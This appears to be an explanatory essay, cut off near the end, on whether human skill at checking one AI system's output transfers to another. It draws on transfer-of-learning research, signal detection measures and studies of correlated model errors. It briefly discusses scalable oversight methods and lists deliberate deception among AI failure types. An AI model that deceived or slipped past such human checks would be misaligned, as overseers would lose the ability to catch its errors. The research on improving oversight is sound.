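# Does Skill at Overseeing One AI System Transfer to Overseeing Another?

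## What would it mean for skill at overseeing AI to transfer?

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. In psychology, transfer is the effect that practice on one task has on performance at another. Suppose an overseer has spent a year reviewing the code that a language model writes for a hospital's software team. She has learned that the model calls functions that do not exist when a library is obscure, and that its code tends to break on empty inputs. The hospital then moves her to checking a different model's summaries of patients' records. Only some of what she learned will help her there, and it is not obvious in advance which parts.

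Her move changes the model, the subject area and the mix of failure types all at once. Failure types are classes of AI error, such as an invented fact, a faulty inference, an omission or a deliberate deception. Bad code often fails because of a logic error, whereas a bad summary may read well but leave out a penicillin allergy.

Any of these changes can happen alone. If the software team had upgraded its model and kept her on the same codebase, only the model might have changed. If the hospital had used the old model and asked her to look for invented facts in its medical summaries, much as she had looked for invented functions in its code, the main change would have been the subject area. If the team had given the same model longer programming jobs, she might have found fewer invented functions and more missing requirements, even though the model and subject stayed the same.

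If a study changes all of this at once and overseers do worse, it can't show which change was responsible. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the debate about transfer had gone unresolved for a century because researchers compared results without specifying how the practised and unpractised tasks differed. They set out nine dimensions along which tasks can differ, and thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for all far transfer, which is transfer between tasks that share little. A model upgrade probably calls for near transfer, between tasks that share a lot, while the hospital move calls for far transfer in every respect.

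Experience with one task can also make performance on another worse. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes this as negative transfer. For example, an overseer who has learned to check less carefully whenever a model cites a source, because the old model's citations were sound, will do badly with a model that makes citations up.

### What an overseer has to be good at

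*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which are features of an output that an overseer takes as signs of trouble. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In this framework, the overseer also needs domain knowledge, an understanding of the system's error modes, and willingness to intervene. For questions of transfer, these requirements fit fairly well into four groups: subject knowledge, knowledge of how the system tends to fail, checking procedures, and readiness to doubt.

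Subject knowledge is the simplest case. It transfers when the new work draws on the same facts, largely regardless of which model did the work. A reviewer who knows Python can use that knowledge to check any model's Python code, but not to judge whether a dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys.

Knowledge of how a system fails transfers only if the new model makes similar errors and those errors look similar on the page. "Language models sometimes invent things" is true of nearly every model, so it transfers easily, but it doesn't tell anyone where to look. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes knowing that models hallucinate from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure. The most immediately useful knowledge, such as "check every call to this library", is likely to go out of date fastest.

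Checking procedures include running the code, tracing a claim to its source, recomputing a figure, and listing what a document should contain before reading it. A procedure transfers only if it is possible in the new setting and the overseer sees that it applies. A reviewer can't run a medical summary like code, but can trace its claims to a patient's record about as well as to a software manual, provided they think of the record as the same sort of source.

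Readiness to doubt can transfer between tasks that share very little, because a suspicious person can doubt any kind of output. But the right amount of doubt depends on how often the new system is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. A reviewer used to a model that erred once in five outputs will waste a lot of time checking one that errs once in two hundred. Moving from the more reliable model to the less reliable one is more dangerous, because the reviewer will doubt too little.

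Thorndike and Woodworth, whose 1901 experiments began the modern study of transfer, held that practice carries over from one task to another only through identical elements, meaning the facts, cues and procedures the tasks share. On this view, any elements shared between overseeing two AI systems would be found in subject knowledge, failure knowledge and procedures. Readiness to doubt fits this view less well, because an overseer can carry it over to another system whether or not it is appropriate there.

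All four parts assume that a competent person could find the error, given time. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. The term's focus has shifted somewhat from the shortage of human attention to the limits of human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that might outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Proposed methods include critique, in which a model points out possible flaws, and debate, in which two models argue before a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" behind all such proposals, in which people want AI's help most where their own judgment is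 unreliable, yet need that judgment to be confident in the help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using these protocols in production as of October 2026.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Suppose the hospital wants to know how good its reviewer is at her new job. It needs both her catch rate, the share of errors that she flags, and her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she flags. The catch rate alone isn't enough because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

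Signal detection theory combines the two. It treats each output as giving rise to some amount of suspicion in the overseer, with more suspicion on average for the bad outputs than for the good ones. The overseer flags whatever exceeds her threshold, the amount of suspicion she needs before acting. Her sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average suspicion that bad outputs arouse and the average that good ones arouse, in units of standard deviation:

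d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. The formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for good and bad outputs, which is only roughly true of real people.

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors can differ greatly in skill. If one has a false alarm rate of 10%, her d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If the other has a false alarm rate of 40%, his d' is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. In a batch of 1,000 summaries with 50 bad ones, both would find 40 of the 50, but she would send back 95 sound summaries and he would send back 380. If she lowered her threshold until she also had a false alarm rate of 40%, she would catch about 97% of the errors. Accuracy is not much better than the catch rate as a measure of skill, since a reviewer who flagged nothing in that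 batch would be right 95% of the time.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this approach for people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Peh and colleagues apply it to tests of AI use at work and warn that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what a catch rate can miss, though its overseers were language models, not people. Five models looked for errors in an AI's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation. The catch rate, pooled over the five models, was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. That model ended up rejecting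 nearly everything, so it would have had a very high catch rate even though it could barely tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Sensitivity and threshold do not necessarily transfer together. The hospital's reviewer could keep her old threshold when she moves to the medical summaries but lose most of her sensitivity. She would flag about as many outputs as before, and look just as diligent to her manager, but she would often flag the wrong ones.

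A person can correctly flag an AI's output as faulty without finding what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on scalable oversight has mostly recorded whether judges reach the right verdict, with much less attention to whether they found the real flaw. Someone who rejects a faulty summary because of a clumsy phrase has caught a bad output, but there is little reason to expect her to do so again with a model that writes more smoothly. Chen and colleagues did check whether people had found the real flaw, and 98% of catches named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets with expert-marked errors, in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, partly so that other researchers could check this too.

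### Putting a number on transfer

The transfer ratio is the gain on an unpractised task divided by the gain on the practised one, after subtracting from each the gain of an untrained group. Suppose reviewers train on model A's output, and their catch rate rises from 60% to 80% on model A and from 55% to 61% on model B, which they never practised on. An untrained group takes the same tests at the same times and gains 2 points on each model. The net gains are 18 points on A and 4 points on B, so the ratio is 4/18, which means about 22% of the benefit carried over.

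The raw figures would have given 6/20, or 30%. People often do better on a second test because they know the format, or because the second set of questions happened to be easier, or because they have spent the intervening month using AI at home. The untrained group picks up all of this and none of the training. Had that group gained 6 points on model B, the right conclusion would have been that nothing transferred, even though the trained reviewers had visibly improved. (This works only if chance decides who gets the training. Volunteers for a course on AI errors may well be improving anyway.)

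Flight instructors worked through the same problem decades ago. *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for the US Air Force, compares student pilots who have practised in a simulator with students who have not. If students need 10 hours in the aircraft without the simulator and 5 hours with it, percent transfer is 50%. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the 5 hours saved divided by the hours spent in the simulator, so it is 1.0 if students spent 5 hours there. Both measure time saved and should not be confused with the transfer ratio. They might be more useful than the transfer ratio to a manager deciding how long to retrain reviewers on a new model.

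The transfer ratio is unstable when the gain on the practised task is small, because that gain is the divisor. The ratio can also fall below zero, which indicates negative transfer. If the trained group had dropped from 55% to 52% on model B while the untrained group gained 2 points, the ratio would be −5/18, or −28%.

A more serious problem is that a ratio of catch rates, like the catch rates themselves, can rise because reviewers flag more, even if their judgment hasn't improved. Suppose that the trained reviewers' false alarm rate on model B rose from 10% to 13% over the course. Their catch rate could then rise from 55% to 61% while d' stayed at 1.4. The course would have made them slightly more suspicious of model B but no better at judging it. So a study of transfer should either report false alarms next to the ratio or calculate the ratio from d'.

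### Spotting AI's writing and spotting AI's mistakes

Much of the research in which people judge the output of several AI systems tests whether they can tell that an AI wrote a text, not whether they can tell that the text is wrong. One likely reason is that experimenters already know which texts they generated with AI, whereas experts need a lot of time to label the errors in a long piece of reasoning.

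The hospital's reviewer doesn't need to work out whether a model wrote a summary, because she knows that a model wrote all of them. The question is whether people who are good at recognising a model's writing have learned something that would also help them find its errors.

The cues people use suggest that skill at detecting AI authorship overlaps only modestly with skill at detecting false claims. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people could tell AI-written non-fiction articles from human-written ones. In the first experiment, five people who often used language models for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones, while four people without that experience flagged 56.7% and about 52%. These rates correspond to a d' of roughly 3.3 and 0.1, a very large difference in skill. But the experienced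 readers relied most on words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic structure and a lack of originality, and a sentence containing "crucial" is no more likely to be false. The guidebook that Russell and colleagues compiled from the readers' explanations does include factual accuracy, so the two skills overlap somewhat.

Studies that had the same people judge whether a text was written by an AI and whether it was accurate found that the two judgments diverged. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell tweets by GPT-3, an early language model, from tweets by real users. But they were good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 when a human had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. In *Intellectual Humility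 as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, by Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), 99 students each read one health dialogue generated by GPT-4. They rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility and the two pseudoscientific ones 3.73 and 3.36. Students who recognised that an AI was involved gave an average rating of 4.11, against 4.18 from those who thought both speakers were human. Because each student read only one dialogue, the study cannot measure how well any individual distinguishes accurate dialogues from pseudoscientific ones, but it shows no sign that recognising the AI made students more sceptical.

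Telling people that an AI wrote something can make them more skeptical without helping them tell true from false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, measuring how accurate headlines seemed and how willing people were to share them. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false. In signal detection terms, this resembles a lower threshold for doubt with no gain in sensitivity.

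Evidence on how well people recognise AI-written text bears mainly on one part of oversight, which is knowing a particular system's habits. If people who learned to recognise one model's prose can also recognise another's, then the models share some habits and people can learn them through use. This would suggest that people can also catch the models' errors only if mistakes affect a model's style, and there is little reason to assume they do when a model writes fluently.

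## What has research on transfer of learning found since 1901?

Around 1900, most writers on education believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that hard study of one subject strengthens general mental powers, such as attention and reasoning, which then work better on everything else. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, searched about fifty textbooks for examples. One author held that arithmetic formed habits of attention and accuracy better than any other elementary subject did. Another valued German because it trained the powers of observation. Thorndike complained that the cruder versions of the doctrine treated the mind as a storage battery that a pupil could charge with judgment through one activity and then use for any other.

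People still rely on the idea of formal discipline. For example, a manager might expect a good proofreader to be good at checking an AI system's code because both jobs need "attention to detail".

Nobody in the following studies judged the output of an AI system, so the studies didn't measure how well people recognise AI writing or find AI errors. A few of the tasks resembled proofreading, though, so they were closer to finding errors.

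### Looking for words on a page

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at noticing one feature of printed words helped people notice others. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s. Before and after the practice, they marked words containing other pairs of letters, picked out the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals, and looked for the 100 misspelled words on a page. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between.

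The five people became much better at finding words with e and s, but less of that improvement carried over to the other tests. Accuracy rose most when the new task shared a letter with the old one. On pages in the same style as the practice pages, the share of target words that people marked rose by 19% for words with s and p, and by 13% for words with e and r. On pages with a different type size and line length, accuracy fell even for e and r, though less than for the other pairs. Gains in speed carried over more easily than gains in accuracy, perhaps because people had formed habits of eye movement that suited any page.

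The eight untrained people took 5% to 14% less time on their second round of tests, but they missed 78 words, up from 58 in the first round. Repeating a test had apparently made them quicker and less careful.

These experiments led to the theory that practice on one task helps with another only through identical elements the tasks share. Thorndike later counted ideas of method and general principles among those elements, so an overseer's habit of tracing each figure to its source would qualify. This broad definition makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, since a defender can nearly always find some shared element once the results are known.

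The rest of the paper covers individuals, whose results varied a great deal. After about 250 minutes of practice at marking English verbs, subject W marked them in 30% less time and with half as many errors. But when W was retested on marking other parts of speech, errors rose from 15 to 50. W's time on that test fell by only 4%, so haste probably doesn't explain the extra errors. Perhaps W had learned to stop at verbs and skip everything else. Yet subject T, who also practised on verbs, then made fewer errors on other parts of speech, 4 instead of 15. A third subject, E. T., made 33 errors instead of 7 on a new pair of letters, but also finished in two-thirds of the time.

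Thorndike and Woodworth did not want readers to rely on any one of these cases. The pages before and after training differed in difficulty, and they had no way to weigh time saved against accuracy lost. "General tendencies are all that we pretend to demonstrate", they wrote. Most of the records are also of limited use for studying oversight, because they give only the words people missed or a single total of errors. We can't tell from them whether someone had gained sensitivity or had only changed their threshold for marking a word.

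Another of the 1901 papers suggests that skill can be even narrower than the letter experiments imply. People practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved more at this than at judging other shapes. Their accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses per size, one such gap could be luck, but in four of the six data sets such gaps were too common for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

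### Small gains over an untrained group

Over the next 25 years psychologists ran many experiments of this kind, and the better ones included an untrained group. In 1911 Sleight divided 84 schoolgirls into four groups. Three groups spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, tables of figures or the gist of prose passages, and the fourth did not practise. All of them took ten memory tests at the beginning, middle and end. The trained groups came out ahead of the untrained one by an average of 9, 5 and 10 points. Practice with the tests themselves raised scores by about 52 points, and without the untrained group Sleight could easily have credited the training with most of that gain.

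A 1916 study by Hewins is closer to what overseers do, because it concerned observation. Hewins had half of 84 first-year botany pupils practise observing plants and recording what they saw. Compared with the others, the practised pupils improved by 34% on tests of biological observation and by 5% on tests of observing other things. If we treat the biological tests as the practised task, the transfer ratio is about 0.16 using these percentages. It rises to about 0.33 using raw points, because the pupils started with higher scores on the non-biological tests.

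Starch had found something similar in 1911, when eight people practiced mental multiplication for two weeks. Their improvement on other arithmetic, minus that of an untrained group, was about 26% of their improvement on the multiplication. Their memory for numbers did not improve.

Attitudes might transfer differently from skills. Squire reported in 1905 that pupils who had learned to write neat arithmetic papers were no neater in language and spelling. In 1908, Ruediger found that neatness seemed to carry over to some extent when teachers presented it as an ideal, even though pupils practised it in only one subject. Similarly, an overseer's readiness to doubt may transfer more widely if the overseer thinks of it as part of the job rather than as specific to one system.

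### Practice that gets in the way

W's 50 errors were one sign of negative transfer, and Kline found another in 1909. People who had practised crossing out the letters e and t improved less at crossing out nouns, verbs and other parts of speech than people who had not practised.

By 1949 there was enough evidence for Charles Osgood to say roughly when to expect this. Much of it came from experiments in which people learned to answer one nonsense syllable with another. In an experiment by Bruce, learning to answer "req" with "kiv" made it easier to learn to answer the similar syllable "reb" with "kiv", but harder to learn to answer "req" with "vor". Earlier practice helps people learn to give an old response to a new signal, but hinders them in learning a new response to an old signal. Osgood also concluded that when both the signal and the response change, interference is greater the more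 the new signal resembles the old one.

If this holds for overseers, a new model should cause the most trouble when it writes just like the old one but makes mistakes in different places. A model with an unfamiliar style should cause less trouble because fewer of its features will trigger old habits. However, findings from nonsense syllables may not apply to medical summaries. Osgood also noted that general practice effects can hide interference, so someone who is getting better at the job overall may still be picking up bad habits.

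### Teaching the principle

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, thought that people carry knowledge to new situations mainly by understanding a general principle, and that the experiments on identical elements had missed this. In an experiment he published in 1908, boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Judd's colleague Scholckow had explained refraction to only one of the two groups of boys. Both groups did about equally well at first, because everyone had to learn to throw the dart. When the water level dropped to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others made large and persistent errors.

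The study became famous even though Judd gave no figures and did not say how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a version of it with 90 boys of about fourteen. They replaced the darts with an air gun because darts bounced off the water. Thirty boys got no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction, and thirty read the same account with an added sentence saying that the deeper the water is, the farther the real object lies from its image. Each boy shot at a target under 6 inches of water until he hit it three times in a row, then did the same at 2 inches.

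Boys given no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots to master the first depth and 6.0 to master the second. Those given the short explanation needed 8.5 and 5.4, and those also given the extra sentence needed 7.7 and 4.6. Only the difference at the second depth between the fullest explanation and none was unlikely to be due to chance.

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory helps transfer, as Judd had said, but their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Boys given the fullest explanation needed about 1.4 fewer shots at each depth, and all three groups needed about 3.1 fewer shots the second time. The explanation therefore helped with both problems, but there is little sign that it increased transfer between them. No group started at 2 inches, where refraction shifts the target less, so some of the improvement may have come from the second problem being easier.

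That one added sentence helped, which is perhaps the most useful result for oversight. The boys learned from it how the error would change when conditions changed. Similarly, the hospital's code reviewer had learned that her model invented functions when a library was obscure.

### Having the knowledge and failing to think of it

A person can know the right principle and still not use it. In 1980 Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at full strength they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and at low strength they affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

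Some of the students had first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads at once. All ten students who read this story found the solution to the puzzle, compared with none of the ten who read no story. But the experimenters had told the readers to try using the story as a hint, and three of them needed a reminder to go back to it.

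In a typical experiment of this kind, about 75% of people who have read the story find the solution when given the hint to use it, but only about 30% find it without the hint, even though they read the story minutes earlier. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 study in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people did significantly better with the hint.

Differences in appearance seem to be much of the reason. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that novices in statistics or programming often use a worked example to solve another problem in the same field, but that people draw analogies unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different. The setting also matters. In an experiment with six minutes between the stories and the puzzle, people showed weak transfer if the context stayed the same and none if it changed.

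People who compare two stories with the same underlying structure are more likely to think of that structure later. In more recent experiments, comparing two unsolved problems also helped people recall a single relevant story they had read earlier, but solving the two problems separately did not.

These findings should make us cautious about tests of overseers. An instruction to find the errors in a set of outputs is already a hint, so a test that includes one measures whether people can use what they know once someone has told them it applies. A reviewer on the ward gets a summary that looks fine and has to think of the relevant failure herself, so skill could transfer well on the test but hardly at all to her work.

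### Elements as rules

Thorndike never offered a good way to count elements. In 1989 the cognitive psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed that the elements are production rules, which are instructions of the form "if this is the goal and this is the situation, then do that". If skill consists of such rules, a researcher can list the rules that two tasks require, count the ones they share and predict how much practice on one task will carry over to the other.

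They tested this with text editors. People who had learned one line editor, in which the user changes a document by typing commands about particular lines, needed to learn very little more to use a second. They also had a smaller head start on a screen editor, which shows the whole page. The two line editors used different commands. They were alike mostly in how a user breaks a change into steps, such as finding the line, finding the word and replacing it.

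Rules of this kind make the idea of identical elements much easier to apply to oversight. "If a summary states a dose, then look up the dose in the patient's chart" will work for any model, but a rule about one troublesome library may stop applying after the next upgrade. Rules also help explain why people failed to see that the general's story applied to the tumour. They may have learned a rule that began with "if an army has to take a fortress", which didn't match the doctor's problem.

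### How far is far?

Researchers usually divide transfer into near and far, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgment. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, count transfer from algebra to geometry as near and transfer from algebra to Chinese as far. They accept that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify.

That is probably true for algebra and Chinese, but less obviously so for a reviewer who moves from one model's medical summaries to another's. Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions are more useful here. Three concern what a person has learned: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether success means greater speed, accuracy or a better approach, and whether the person must recognise unaided that the skill applies. The other six describe the change of context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose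 of the task, whether people work alone or in a group, and the format of the material.

A model upgrade may change none of the six context dimensions. The reviewer has the same desk, patients and forms. But if the new model invents facts in different places, her old procedure may stop working, and she has to rely on the principle behind it. This is very near transfer by the usual definition, yet it could still be hard. A move to another hospital might change nearly everything about the context and cause no trouble, as long as the model and the records stay the same. None of the nine dimensions specifically covers how similar two tasks' errors are, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

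### Learning the next task faster

Most of the experiments so far gave people a new task and measured how well they did it straight away. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that this misses much of what education does. They pointed out that people taking such tests can't consult books or colleagues, get feedback or try again. They proposed asking instead whether earlier learning prepares people to learn something new.

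In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to protect bald eagles. Neither group's plans were any good, so by the usual test college had taught the older students nothing relevant. But when both groups listed questions they would want to research, the fifth-graders asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked how eagles depend on their habitat. The college students' questions would have led to a much better plan.

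In the first of their 1901 papers, Thorndike and Woodworth conceded that practicing one ability might not improve a second but might still help people improve it faster, an effect their experiments could not detect.

Both kinds of transfer matter to a hospital, at different times. An experienced reviewer may do no better than a novice on the first day with a new model, but then reach a good standard in a week when the novice needs a month. Measuring the hours of retraining saved, as flight instructors do, would capture this advantage, which a first-day test would miss. But patients also rely on the summaries from the first week, and a reviewer learns only if someone tells her which errors she let through.

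### What brain training showed

By far the largest body of modern evidence on far transfer concerns cognitive training, which aims to improve general mental abilities through demanding exercises. Some programmes use video games, music or chess. Many others train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Supporters of these programmes reason that if working memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should improve reasoning of every kind. Advocates of formal discipline promised similarly broad improvement.

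In 2019 Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined this evidence in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, a second-order meta-analysis covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis does the same with the averages from several meta-analyses, and also estimates how much of the variation between them comes from real differences, such as the trainees' age, and how much from sampling error.

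The researchers built three models. They used the first to test whether working-memory training improved scores on memory tests, which they counted as near transfer. They used the second to test whether it improved anything else, such as reasoning or language. For the third, they added six more meta-analyses, on video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise. The results are in standard deviations, so 0.30 would be 4.5 points on an IQ scale.

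| Model | Samples | All studies | Studies with active controls | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

An active control group does another demanding activity that its members might expect to help. People who know they are in a training programme may try harder on the final test, and comparing them with people who did nothing would count that placebo effect as transfer. Publication bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Sala and colleagues corrected for it mainly by checking whether less precise studies reported larger effects and estimating what a perfectly precise study would have found.

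Near transfer remained after both adjustments and was largest in children, but far transfer disappeared. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers found no sign of real differences in far transfer between the programmes or the groups of people.

When their main test gave no sign of a positive effect, the researchers generally picked the corrected estimate closest to zero, which favours a conclusion of zero. This matters less because the estimates with active controls were already down to 0.03 and 0.04 before any correction. The small size of the original studies is a bigger concern. The typical study had about 20 people per group, and reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 175 per group.

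Two of the same researchers updated the figures for children in 2020, using 41 studies of working-memory training. Near transfer was 0.47 on tests that closely resembled the training and 0.26 on other kinds of memory test. Far transfer was 0.14 compared with groups that did nothing, but only 0.03 compared with active control groups, with a margin of error that included zero. The gains were smaller on tests that were less like the training, much as the theory of identical elements would predict.

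Even the near transfer may not mean that trainees' memories improved. Sala and colleagues think it more likely that the trainees picked up strategies that suit a certain type of test.

### The case for the defence

Many researchers in the field are still optimistic. In 2019 Shawn Green and 47 others published recommendations for future studies and called for more funding. They argued that "brain training" is not a useful category, because programmes differ and each will have its own pattern of effects. They also thought that differences in method made results very hard to compare, even in a meta-analysis. If they are right, an average across programmes could hide one that works.

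Gobet and Sala reply that the data don't support this claim. If some programmes worked and others didn't, results would vary by more than chance allows, and for far transfer they hardly do. When hundreds of studies test an effect of zero, some will have positive results by chance. Their argument seems to me the better one about the programmes studied so far, though it doesn't apply to untried ones.

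Au and colleagues criticized the reliance on active control groups. In a 2020 analysis, they found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, which would make adjusting for placebo effects unnecessary. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer, and left out all studies after 2016. They also dispute which control groups count as active. In several studies of older adults by a laboratory in Padua, for example, the control group often filled in biographical questionnaires, and that laboratory reported much larger effects than others that used the same training.

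Action video games are perhaps the best remaining candidate. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bediou and colleagues estimated their effect at 0.34. But the results were skewed in a way that suggests negative findings were missing, and one research group reported much larger effects than the others.

Another defence is that training helps some people and not others. This could be true even if the average effect is close to zero. If one trainee in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.03, which is about what the studies with active controls show before correction. Gobet and Sala therefore go a little too far in calling the defence absurd. They argue that when the average effect is zero, any real benefit to some trainees would imply real harm to others. Their stronger point is that nobody has shown that a group that benefits exists. Defenders usually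 cite evidence that people who improve most on the training also improve most on other tests, or that those who start lowest gain most, but both patterns can appear without any transfer.

### Transfer to the workplace

Research on workplace training uses the word "transfer" in a different sense, usually to mean that employees use on the job what they learned on a course, whether or not the job has changed. Brian Blume and colleagues pooled 89 such studies in 2010 and found more transfer among people with higher cognitive ability, conscientiousness and motivation, and in workplaces that supported the use of the new skill.

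Most of these factors mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, where the learner has to decide how to apply general ideas, than for closed skills, such as using software in a prescribed way. Checking AI output involves both kinds of skill. Blume and colleagues also found that the links between these factors and transfer looked stronger than they should when the same person supplied all the information at the same time, for example by rating both their own motivation and their own use of the training.

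This literature contains little evidence about how far a skill transfers from one AI system to another, but it does suggest a more ordinary obstacle. A reviewer may know that she should trace a claim to its source, and see that the rule applies to a new model's summaries, but still not do it because her manager expects forty summaries an hour.

### From brain training to overseers

Training in oversight may still carry over to new systems or subjects, despite the zero effect found for far transfer. Brain training tries to improve a general capacity in the hope that everything that depends on it will improve too. A course for overseers would mostly teach facts, cues and procedures. Knowing that models sometimes cite papers that don't exist can help an overseer with a second model without improving their memory or reasoning, as long as the second model does the same and the overseer thinks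 of it.

This is compatible with Sala and colleagues' recommendation that education and professional training concentrate on knowledge of particular domains. They say that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined, but then call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition.

The finding of zero transfer does count against preparing overseers with exercises meant to sharpen concentration or general vigilance so that they notice more errors of every kind. Such exercises are very close to what the studies tested, and I expect them to fail. The finding also counts against the assumption that long experience of checking one thing makes someone a good checker in general. Naomi Norsworthy, a contemporary of Thorndike's, found no correlation between people's accuracy at noticing misspelled words and their accuracy at multiplication.

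For training in knowledge and procedures, the small early experiments, despite their flaws, are a better guide than the huge modern meta-analysis. The botany pupils carried over between a sixth and a third of what they gained, and the people who practised multiplication carried over about a quarter. These modest amounts came from tests in which people knew what they were supposed to do, and from tasks in which the things worth noticing did not change. The parts of a leaf stay the same from year to year, whereas a single update by the developer can change what an AI model gets wrong.

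## How alike are the errors of different AI systems?

Knowing how one AI system fails helps someone oversee another only where the two fail in similar ways. Researchers can study how often this happens without testing people, by giving several models the same work and comparing their mistakes. Most of the studies below use this method. The last few tested software for detecting AI-written text, so they concern authorship rather than errors.

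### Counting shared failures

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect the second model to fail on 20% of the 200 questions the first got wrong, so they would share 40 errors, or 4% of all the questions. If they share 120, or 12%, the overlap is strong, because the second model fails on 60% of the questions the first got wrong, compared with 20% of all the questions.

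A raw count of shared failures can mislead, because two poor models will share many even if they have nothing else in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate chance from genuine similarity with a formula:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same items. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. In the example, the first term is 0.04, which leaves 0.08 for the second. The square root is 0.16, so r is 0.08 divided by 0.16, or 0.5.

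Two models that work differently can still have highly correlated errors, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and that each model gets 80% of those wrong but only 5% of the other 800. Each model still gets 200 wrong. If their failures are unrelated within each group, both models will get about 128 hard questions and 2 easy ones wrong. That is 13% of all the questions, slightly more than the 12% that looked striking.

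An overseer could still use this kind of overlap by checking the hard questions more carefully, whichever model answered them. But she would need to know which questions are hard for models, and they may not be the ones that look hard to her.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than they would have by chance. The paper used results from two public leaderboards. On Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions), pairs that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

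Pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair, after allowing for whether they came from the same company. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

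These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two test-takers who don't know the answer will often pick the same one. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves, so they could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

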